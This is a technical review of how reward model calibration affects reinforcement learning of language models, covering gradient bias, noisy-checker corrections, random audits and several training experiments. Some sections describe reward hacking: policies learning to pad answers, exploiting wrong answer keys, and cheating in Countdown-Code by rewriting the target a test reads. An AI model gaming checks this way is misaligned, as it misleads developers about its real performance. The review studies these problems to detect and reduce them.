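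Calibration does not make the training signal unbiased, as a policy with one parameter $\theta$ shows. The policy gives the right answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise a wrong one. At $\theta=0$ it is right half the time, so a reward model that scores every answer 0.5 is calibrated. The derivative of $\log\pi$ is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. If an answer key assigns reward 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, the expected gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the constant score, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

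Miscalibration does not always increase the variance of the gradient, although Shum and colleagues claim that it does. A reward model that scores every response 0 is badly miscalibrated here, but the gradient it produces is always zero and so has no variance. Their decomposition contains a covariance term that can be negative, which they overlook when they derive their inequality from it.

### The condition that does work

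Subtracting one side of the claimed equation from the other gives the condition for an unbiased gradient:

$$E_\pi\big[(r-c)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=0.$$

The gradient is unbiased if, among responses to the same prompt, the reward model's error is uncorrelated with every component of $\nabla\log\pi$. For each prompt, $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's responses because their probabilities sum to 1. An error that is the same for every response therefore has no effect on the expected gradient, and the bias for that prompt equals the covariance between the error and $\nabla\log\pi$.

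Calibration does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. It makes $E[(r-c)\,h(r)]=0$ for every function $h$ of the score $r$, but an unbiased gradient needs $E[(r-c)\,f(y)]=0$ for each component $f$ of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is a function of the response $y$. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group in a chosen collection, to make predictions accurate for many overlapping groups of people. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the errors average zero within each group. Both conditions extend from groups to general functions, and the condition for an unbiased gradient is multiaccuracy with respect to the components of $\nabla\log\pi$.

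How much this demands depends on what the policy can learn. The one-parameter policy has a single function to satisfy. At the other extreme is a policy with a separate parameter for every response. Write $e_j$ for the error on response $j$ and $\bar e$ for the average error on the prompt. The bias in the gradient for that response's parameter is then

$$\pi(j)\,(e_j-\bar e),$$

which is zero for every response only if the errors are all equal. The reward model would have to match the answer key exactly, apart from a constant.

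A language model lies between these extremes. It has billions of parameters, but an update that favours one response also favours similar ones. Developers cannot test the reward model's errors against every component of the gradient, but they can test them against a few features that a policy easily learns to change, such as length, formatting, stock phrases or the language of the answer. They would also need to repeat the test, because $\nabla\log\pi$ and the distribution of responses both change with every update.

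Multicalibration extends the earlier result on selection by score alone, so its guarantee holds beyond a single gradient step. Suppose a score is calibrated within each of several groups of responses to a prompt, such as short and long answers. Its average then still equals accuracy under any policy that changes only how often each combination of score and group occurs.

### A calibrated reward for padding

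Suppose a policy writes 190 answers to one prompt, padding some with needless steps, and the reward model can't tell the padded answers from the careful ones.

| Type of answer | Number | Score | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.8 | 78 (86.7%) |
| Padded | 10 | 0.8 | 2 (20%) |
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.2 | 18 (20%) |

The reward model is perfectly calibrated on this prompt, because 80 of the 100 answers with score 0.8 are correct and 18 of the 90 answers with score 0.2 are correct.

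Now let one parameter control how often the policy pads, through the same S-shaped curve as before. Padded answers have an average score of 0.8 and ordinary ones 0.5, so the reward's gradient favours padding. But only 20% of padded answers are correct, compared with 53.3% of ordinary ones. The share of padded answers is $p=10/190$, and the two gradients are

$$p(1-p)(0.8-0.5)=+0.015,\qquad p(1-p)(0.2-0.533)=-0.017.$$

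The calibrated reward therefore moves this parameter in the wrong direction.

| Share of answers that are padded | Average score | Accuracy | Accuracy at score 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 82% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 27% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |

In the third row, nine in ten answers scored 0.8 are padded, up from one in ten.

Training encourages padding only if padded answers score higher on average than the alternatives. Had ordinary answers averaged 0.9, the same reward would have discouraged padding. The policy must also be able to pad more without solving more problems. A network can learn to pad its answers to every prompt at once, while raising an ordinary answer's score from 0.2 to 0.8 may require better reasoning. The harm comes from an update that treats padded answers as a group, whereas the exact KL optimum would keep the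 mix of answers scoring 0.8 at nine to one. Something similar may have happened with the process reward model that Agrawal and colleagues used, which favoured long, repetitive wrong answers.

One fix is to calibrate padded and ordinary answers separately, which gives padded answers a score of 0.2 and the better ordinary answers a score of 0.867. A cruder fix is to subtract 0.6 from every padded answer's score and add 0.033 to every ordinary answer's score. The errors then average zero within each group, and the gradient for padding is exactly right. But the new scores are not calibrated, because answers that score 0.833 are correct 86.7% of the time. Calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct gradient on this parameter. Both fixes require the developer to know that padding is the feature to check.

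### Correcting a checker's random errors

The earlier example with rewards of 1.125 and −0.125 made a randomly erring checker unbiased for each response. The same method works when the two error rates differ. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, take the correction from earlier work on noisy labels. With false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$, it pays

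$$\frac{1-a}{1-a-b}\ \text{for an acceptance},\qquad \frac{-a}{1-a-b}\ \text{for a rejection}.$$

Here that means 1.286 and −0.143, so correct answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0.

A calibrated score for the same verdict is the probability that the answer is correct given the verdict, which depends on how often the policy is right. If it is right half the time, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.40/0.45 = 0.889 and a rejected one with probability 0.10/0.55 = 0.182. Both methods score an accepted answer above a rejected one, and because each uses only two distinct values, GRPO produces the same advantages from either pair, while Dr. GRPO produces different ones. The last column below shows how much more a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one to the same prompt.

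| Reward | Policy's accuracy on the prompt | Acceptance | Rejection | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | any | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1.00 |
| Raw verdict | any | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated | 10% | 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.31 |
| Calibrated | 50% | 0.889 | 0.182 | 0.49 |
| Calibrated | 90% | 0.986 | 0.667 | 0.22 |

When errors are random, the calibrated reward pushes the update in the right direction on every prompt. But it weights some prompts more than others, so the combined update over many prompts is still biased relative to the update from an answer key. The raw verdicts instead shrink every prompt's update by the same factor, $J$, which is 0.70 here.

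El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels their correction. For GRPO, they instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, calculated by subtracting the variance due to the checker's errors. For Dr. GRPO, they use the corrected rewards directly. They tested this with artificial errors and then with existing reward models, whose scores they converted to accept or reject. To estimate a reward model's error rates, they set aside 20% of the data and corrupted half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. The table shows some of the Dr. GRPO results.

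| Policy and test | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected | No errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 69.40% | 71.17% | 74.33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 59.84% | 71.04% | 65.69% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 39.49% | 45.16% | 52.24% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 24.87% | 31.58% | 52.24% |
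| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM reward model | 52.52% | 59.21% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS (code) | RM-Mistral-7B reward model | 9.01% | 10.50% | – |

The correction helped in each of these runs, but debiasing may not be the reason. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift in the corrected rewards, so under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1.43 for the error rates in the table's first row. Raising the learning rate and lowering the weight of the KL penalty would have much the same effect. This could explain why Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones, which debiasing alone shouldn't cause. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser.

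Their GRPO results suggest how much such runs vary. By their own argument, correcting the rewards but keeping the ordinary division by the standard deviation should leave training unchanged. With one reward model, however, this version reached 72.82% on GSM8K, while the uncorrected version reached 76.47%. This drop of 3.65 points is probably random variation, though they read it as confirmation that the correction also needs the adjusted division. It is larger than the gain from the full method, which reached 79.12%, 2.65 points above the uncorrected version.

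Even if the gains are real, the corrected reward models were still biased on individual responses, because a reward model tends to repeat its errors. The correction only makes the errors average to zero over all correct answers and over all wrong ones. It actually increases the reward for an answer that the reward model wrongly accepts.

### When errors depend on the question

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for checker errors. The backward correction turns the checker's verdict into an unbiased reward and requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the gradient so that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, and it requires only the false-negative rate.

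The correction needs only one error rate, the false-negative rate $b$. Suppose the same checker gives a reward of $b$ for an acceptance and $b-1$ for a rejection, here +0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate. Wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70. False positives make this average penalty smaller but don't change which answers receive it. These rewards are the raw verdicts minus a constant, so subtracting the group mean afterwards would undo the correction. Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to come after group normalisation.

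Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this requires rechecking about 10% of the rejections. When the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction was more stable than the backward correction under heavy noise, presumably because the latter divides by $1-a-b$, which magnifies the noise as the checker gets worse.

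Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors that depend on the question. They used a model's own wrong answers as answer keys. In an earlier dataset built this way, at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Removing those left 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong keys. With wrong keys on half of the training problems, the forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO, and both scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data. Gupta and Joshi add that the correction failed even when it had the true error rates.

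On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which the policy is likely to give because the key came from a similar model. Suppose 30% of wrong answers match the wrong key. On those problems, a correct answer receives 0.3 less reward on average than a wrong one, while on correctly labelled problems it receives 1 more. If half the keys are wrong, the overall false positive and false negative rates are 15% and 50%, which look like those of a poor but usable checker. A correction based on these averages treats both kinds of problem alike, so the policy keeps learning the wrong answers on problems with wrong keys.

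Zhu and Kang found that a policy trained only on wrong answer keys earned 149% more reward than one trained on clean data, but was 9 points less accurate on MATH-500. Such errors also occur in practice. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

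### Unbiased rewards from random audits

A developer with access to a trusted check, such as an expert or a full test suite, can get an unbiased reward without assuming anything about the reward model's errors. The method is to check a random sample of responses and give each the reward

$$\hat r = s+\frac{m}{q}\,(c-s),$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $q$ is the probability of an audit, and $m$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. Since $m$ averages $q$, the reward averages $s+(c-s)=c$ for every response, however wrong the score is and whatever pattern the errors follow.

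With an audit rate of 10%, a wrong answer scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 nine times in ten. In the remaining case, the audit finds the error and the reward is 0.9 − 10 × 0.9 = −8.1. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, which is correct for a wrong answer. The standard deviation is 2.7, three times the size of the error, whereas an answer key's rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 across the responses to a prompt.

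Calibration is useful here because it reduces this noise. The variance that audits add to one response's reward is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,(c-s)^2,$$

so averaged over responses it is $(1-q)/q$ times the Brier score. At an audit rate of 10%, Model A from the background table, with a Brier score of 0.20, adds a variance of 1.80. The uninformative Model B adds 2.16, and using no reward model at all, which means setting $s=0$, adds 5.40. Among all ways of transforming a reward model's raw score, the calibrated one has the lowest Brier score and therefore adds the least noise. The audits remove the bias, and a well-calibrated, informative score means that they have less to correct.

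Some developers may want to audit more often where the score is uncertain. If scores are calibrated, the expected squared error of a score $s$ is $s(1-s)$, and a fixed audit budget produces the least noise when the audit rate is proportional to the square root of that error. A response with score 0.5 would then be audited about five times as often as one with score 0.99. This saves money on average, but confident errors are rarely audited and get very large corrections when they are. If any response has an audit rate of zero, its reward is no longer unbiased.

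In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards of this type. In one of their two environments, Countdown-Code, the model combines given numbers to reach a target and writes its solution to a file that a test reads. It can cheat by writing a different target into the file. A basic test misses this, but a stricter one catches it. Training started from a 3-billion-parameter model that already cheated in about a quarter of its responses.

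Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1.2 for passing the initial test and 0.2 for an honest failure. They wanted cheating to earn −0.8 on average, as far below the reward for an honest failure as the reward for a pass is above it. When they audited a random 28% of passes, unaudited cheats still received 1.2, so the cheats they caught had to receive −5.94 to bring the average to −0.8. They prove that the expected gradient is the same as if they had audited every pass, provided the algorithm subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

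Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this result because it caps the effect of a large penalty. In a group of eight, a response's advantage can't fall below −2.47, however large its penalty. When one response gets a very large penalty, the other seven all get advantages of about +0.35, including any cheats that the audit missed. For a group with four cheats and four honest failures, Li and colleagues summed the cheats' expected advantages and divided by the group size. The result was −0.468 with a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. With random audits it was +0.016, so the supposedly unbiased reward provided almost no pressure against cheating.

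### The price of staying unbiased

In Countdown-Code, the unbiased rewards reduced cheating but produced less capable models than a method that audits whole groups. Li and colleagues' group method starts with the groups that have the fewest passes, because an undetected cheat gets the largest advantage there. It gives every cheat it catches a fixed penalty of −0.8 and doesn't adjust for the chance of an audit, so its expected update differs from that of a full audit. With the same audit budget, policies trained with the unbiased reward ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower in held-out accuracy across three random seeds. Policies trained with a second unbiased method, which corrects the advantages of a whole group at once, ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower.

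Auditing every pass gave results within about two points of the targeted method, so the update that the unbiased methods estimate was a good one. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortfall came from noise in the estimates and from how the methods allocated their audits. In one run, giving more audits to groups with few passes made up most of the shortfall while keeping the estimate unbiased. In their other environment, which used LeetCode problems, the group correction performed about as well as the targeted method. The runs lasted only 40 steps, which left little time for noise to average out.

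Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that some of this noise is unavoidable. They consider a training step with $n$ prompts whose responses have both trusted labels and reward model scores, and $N$ further prompts whose responses have only scores. A method called prediction-powered training combines three gradients:

$$g = g_n^{\text{true}}+\lambda\left(g_N^{\text{score}}-g_n^{\text{score}}\right).$$

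The two score gradients in the brackets have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and $g$ is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=N/(N+n)$ gives the doubly robust version. If the reward model's gradients resemble the true ones, the difference also cancels some of the noise in the first term.

If the true and score gradients have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, and the variance for one labelled prompt is $\sigma^2$, the variance of $g$ can't fall below

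$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the best unbiased combination has 36% of the variance of training on the labels alone, which is like having 2.8 times as many labels. More labels or a better reward model would reduce the variance further, but scoring more prompts with the same reward model wouldn't.

Frankel and colleagues therefore give up strict unbiasedness. They put a weight $a$ on the trusted labels, which leaves a fraction $1-a$ of the reward model's bias in the gradient. If $B$ is the size of that bias and $S/n$ is the minimum variance above, then with plentiful scores the expected squared error is smallest at

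$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

When the squared bias equals the minimum variance, the best weight is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. The closer the reward model is to the truth, the less weight the labels get. For GRPO, Frankel and colleagues normalise the trusted rewards and the scores separately, because dividing by the standard deviation after mixing them would give a different gradient. They re-estimate the weights at every step as the policy changes. They report better results than earlier methods in experiments with few labels, including GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school-level mathematics.

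Frankel and colleagues' formula minimises the error of a single step, so it understates the danger of bias over a long run. Noise partly cancels from step to step, but a bias that always favours padding adds up. If each step has a bias of 0.01 and independent noise of 0.1, both contribute about 1 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bias contributes 100 and the noise 10. They also describe a variant that removes the bias over time. A small bias is probably a good trade unless it consistently rewards a habit that the policy can learn.

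### Extreme scores

The reward models considered so far give scores between 0 and 1, so their errors can't exceed 1. Many reward models have no such limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how well a KL penalty protects against errors in an unbounded reward. It writes the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error, and finds that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

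A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$ with $k>0$. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a response has a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the new policy is hardly any better than the old one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

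With a standard normal distribution, the 1% policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, so the KL penalty would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Without the independence assumption, an error that averages zero at every true value is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses with quality between −1 and 1, and it scores all others exactly. Selecting ever higher scores doesn't select ever better responses, because high scores come far more often from mediocre responses with large positive errors than from responses that are really that good. Above a score of 4,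 there are over 500 such mediocre responses for each one whose true quality is above 4. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but they are right that it is finite.

Calibration would help in this example. Responses with a raw score of 2 have an average quality of 0.87, while those with a raw score of 4 average only 0.29. A calibrated score would rank the first group higher and remove the incentive to seek extreme raw scores. This works because the unreliable responses can be identified by their raw scores. The padded answers in the earlier example had the same raw score as good ones, so recalibration could not separate them.

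Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw over-optimisation in their reward models, which Kwa and colleagues think is most likely because errors and true quality are not independent.

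Scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, and a small change in the policy can raise their average only by a limited amount. Raising the average by $\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2\delta^2$ from the starting policy, so a gain of 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 0.5. A strong KL penalty therefore keeps the policy close to its starting accuracy. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward can do harm when the true value is unbounded, as with a trading program's profits. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so limiting its estimate to the range from 0 to 1 loses nothing.

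The limits disappear if a developer uses the reward model's raw output instead. SWE-RM, for example, computes its score from the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The difference between these is the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which has no upper limit. Going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999999 adds less than 0.01 to the score but 9.2 to the log-odds, as much as going from 0.01 to 0.99. A policy trained on log-odds would gain as much from making the reward model slightly more certain of an answer it already accepts as from turning an almost certainly wrong answer into an almost certainly right one. To confirm that a score of 0.999999 is calibrated, a developer would need millions of labelled responses with that score.

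## Do better calibrated rewards train better policies?

A reward can be useful even if it doesn't give an unbiased gradient. If policies trained on better calibrated rewards reliably end up more accurate, developers have a good reason to calibrate. Several groups have trained policies this way with encouraging results, but in their comparisons the better calibrated reward also differed in some other way, usually by ranking responses better.

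### Two verifiers for programming agents

Shum and colleagues built reward models for programming agents, which are language models that fix reported bugs by editing files and running commands. Each reward model is given the full record of an attempt and asked whether the attempt solved the problem. Its score is the probability that it outputs YES rather than NO.

Two early reward models, verifier A and verifier B, looked equally good when tested by best-of-$n$ selection on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked software problems. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 points with B. But when policies were trained against the two verifiers, the run with A improved smoothly, while the run with B became unstable and collapsed.

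Verifier B had about three times verifier A's calibration error, and its AUC was 0.095 lower. Best-of-$n$ depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses the scores of all 16 attempts in a group, so a verifier can select well and still give a poor training signal. B may have failed because its scores weren't probabilities, or because it was worse at telling failed attempts from successful ones. The two verifiers were also trained on different data, as were the reward models in a later comparison.

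| | Verifier A | Verifier B | "Poorly calibrated" model | SWE-RM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| Solved to unsolved attempts | 2:1 | 1:4 | 1:2 | 2:1 |
| Attempts came from | several models | one other model | one other model | several models |
| Problem collections | several | one | one | several |

In the ideal case, changing the ratio of solved to unsolved attempts shifts a classifier's log-odds by a constant. Going from 2:1 to 1:4 divides the odds by eight, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.11. This makes the scores poorly calibrated but doesn't change the order of the attempts, and a Platt fit would correct it. The shift can't explain the gap in AUC, so B must also have been worse at telling good attempts from bad ones.

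In a separate experiment, Shum and colleagues varied only the ratio. On attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, changing it from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. Training a policy against each of these reward models would have come much closer to isolating the effect of calibration, but they report no such runs.

The main training runs used SWE-RM, the final reward model. The policy trained on a hybrid reward, which added SWE-RM's score to the unit test result, reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on the tests alone. This shows that a learned score can add information to a test suite. The comparison doesn't test the effect of calibration, because neither run used a badly calibrated score.

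On four other benchmarks, they also tested a policy trained on the "poorly calibrated" reward model.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

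The last row is much worse than the others, but the name of its reward model is misleading, because the model was trained on a twentieth of SWE-RM's data and Shum and colleagues describe its AUC as lower too. They found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at best-of-$n$ as $n$ grew, because a single very high score could cause a failed attempt to be selected. The reward model in the last row was trained on close to that number of examples, so it may well have had errors that a policy could exploit.

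Their algorithm also divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation and had no KL penalty, so shifting or rescaling all the scores uniformly would have had no effect. The damage must have come from misranked attempts or from uneven distortion of the gaps between scores. Shum and colleagues' mathematical argument that miscalibration biases the gradient fails for the reason given earlier, but their experiments do show that best-of-$n$ results are a poor guide for choosing a reward model to train against.

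### A judge with a calibrated readout

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a better controlled comparison. Their method, reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards (RLCDR), uses a language model of about 27 billion parameters as the judge. An extra output layer, trained for general decision making, turns the model's internal state into probabilities over a list of options. To score a response, they ask the judge whether the final answer is correct or incorrect, without showing it the answer key. They repeat the question with the options reversed, average the two results to remove any preference for the first option, and pass the average through a Platt fit.

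For comparison, they built a softmax judge from the same 27-billion-parameter model. It used the same prompt and also averaged over option orders, but its score came from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters as its next token. They fitted Platt scaling to this judge too, on the same 1,024 labelled answers. They also trained one policy with rewards from the answer key and another with rewards from coin flips. The coin-flip policy served as a control because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

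Every run trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on the same 5,584 MATH problems for 100 updates, with eight responses per prompt and the Dr. GRPO form of the advantage. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems per year.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 tokens |
| Coin flips | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 tokens |
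| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 tokens |
| RLCDR | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 tokens |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 tokens |

RLCDR did about as well on MATH-500 as training with rewards from the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.75 to +1.50 points. It beat training with coin-flip rewards by 4.0 points, so the reward caused most of the improvement. This is good evidence that a judge without reference answers can train a small policy on problems of this difficulty.

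The relevant comparison for calibration is with the softmax judge, which RLCDR beat by 1.3 points (interval −0.5 to +3.1, $p=0.16$), so Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains a better policy. Halfway through training, the softmax judge was ahead by 74.8% to 73.9%, although a second evaluation of the same RLCDR checkpoint gave 74.85%. The interval also excludes variation between training runs, because each reward was used in only one run.

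The two judges may have affected training differently, since the policies trained on RLCDR and on the answer key both learned to write longer solutions and the one trained on the softmax judge didn't. If the difference is real, calibration isn't the only possible explanation. RLCDR's calibration error on the policy's responses was about half the softmax judge's, but RLCDR also ranked those responses better, with an AUC of 0.956 against 0.943. In groups with exactly one correct answer, RLCDR gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge and 12.5% for guessing.

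Both judges had also been through the same calibration procedure, so the experiment compares two ways of reading a score out of a language model. Testing calibration would require training against the same judge with and without its Platt fit. With RLCDR, the fit would probably make little difference. The fitted values were $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$, which turn raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.85 and 0.06. The gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.79, and Dr. GRPO's updates depend only on the gap.

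The same step changed the softmax judge's scores more, as its raw scores were overconfident. With $a=0.718$ and $b=-0.799$, the gap between raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.60. Unless the optimiser compensated for the smaller rewards, calibration may even have slightly slowed the training of the policy that used this judge.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small difference between the policies to the make-up of the groups. In 57% of them, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the better judge had no correct answer to rank above a wrong one. Its advantage could appear in only about 1,400 of the 3,200 groups. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that harder problems would reveal a larger difference between the judges, at least where the policy sometimes succeeds.

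### Training on hard problems

They then trained on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight, though without a softmax judge for comparison. For these runs they added credit for partial progress. The judge estimates which step contains the first error, and from this they compute $g$, the expected share of the steps that come before it. With $r$ as the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, the reward is

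$$r+0.5\,(1-r)\,g.$$

A response with a 20% chance of being correct and a likely error halfway through gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In another run, correct answers got a reward of 1, and only answers that the answer key rejected got partial credit.

| Reward, 50 updates on hard problems | MATH-500 | Hardest level of MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Judge only | 74.1% | 48.9% |
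| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key and partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The partial credit contained information about where answers went wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed answers and had the policy start again from just before or just after the step the judge had flagged. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time from before that step and 6.9% from after it, compared with 9.1% and 9.7% for steps chosen at random. But adding the partial credit to the answer key gained only 0.4 points, well within the noise.

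The judge-only run scored 1.2 points lower than the answer-key run. That gap isn't significant either, but the judge-only run also had lower accuracy on the training problems near the end of training, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%. The paper attributes the shortfall to overconfidence, because the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were.

I'm not convinced that overconfidence is the problem. An equal overestimate on every response would cancel out, so the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers is what matters. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. About half of that 0.41 is partial credit, which the formula includes by design. Wrong answers had an average progress score of 0.51 before training. If that held during training, the underlying probabilities averaged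 about 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate on about a hundred labelled hard answers. As a rough check, suppose every correct answer scored 0.63 and every wrong one 0.21. Halving the odds would lower the average score to 0.18, close to the true rate of 0.17. But the two scores would become 0.46 and 0.12, narrowing the gap between them from 0.42 to 0.34. Recalibration would therefore fix the average but weaken the training signal. A judge that better separates correct from wrong answers in this hard set would help more.

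All these results come from one seed, one small policy and one subject. The judge has about 16 times as many parameters as the policy, so the gains may come from a strong model teaching a weak one rather than from better calibration. The softmax judge is the same size as RLCDR's, and its policy gained 3.35 points, nearly three-quarters of RLCDR's 4.65, which supports this reading. Agnihotri and Kapoor haven't yet trained against an ordinary reward model or a judge that writes out its reasoning.

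### Step scores that multiply to a probability

Calibration can also enter when a reward model is built, instead of as a correction at the end. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, did this for process reward models with a method called conditional reward modelling. For each step $t$, their model estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at that step, given that it was still sound before. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps is correct is then

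$$S=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

The reward for each step is $\log(1-h_t)$, so the rewards add up to $\log S$. If $h$ is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 over three steps, $S$ is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68. The step rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.22, which add up to $\log 0.68$.

Zhang and colleagues train the reward model by minimising $-\log S$ on correct solutions and $-\log(1-S)$ on incorrect ones, plus a term for locating the first bad step. The first two terms are the same cross-entropy that Platt scaling minimises, and their expected value is lowest when $S$ is the true probability that a solution is correct. But they don't report a calibration error, so we don't know how well calibrated the trained model was.

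The policies were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RLOO. The alternative reward methods were PQM (which learns to rank steps), PURE (which values a step by the lowest reward still to come), and a standard process reward model.

| Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard process reward model | 71.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 36.7% | 26.6% |
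| Conditional reward model | 77.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% |
| Answer key | 76.2% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Conditional reward model and answer key | 80.4% | 42.1% | 33.3% |

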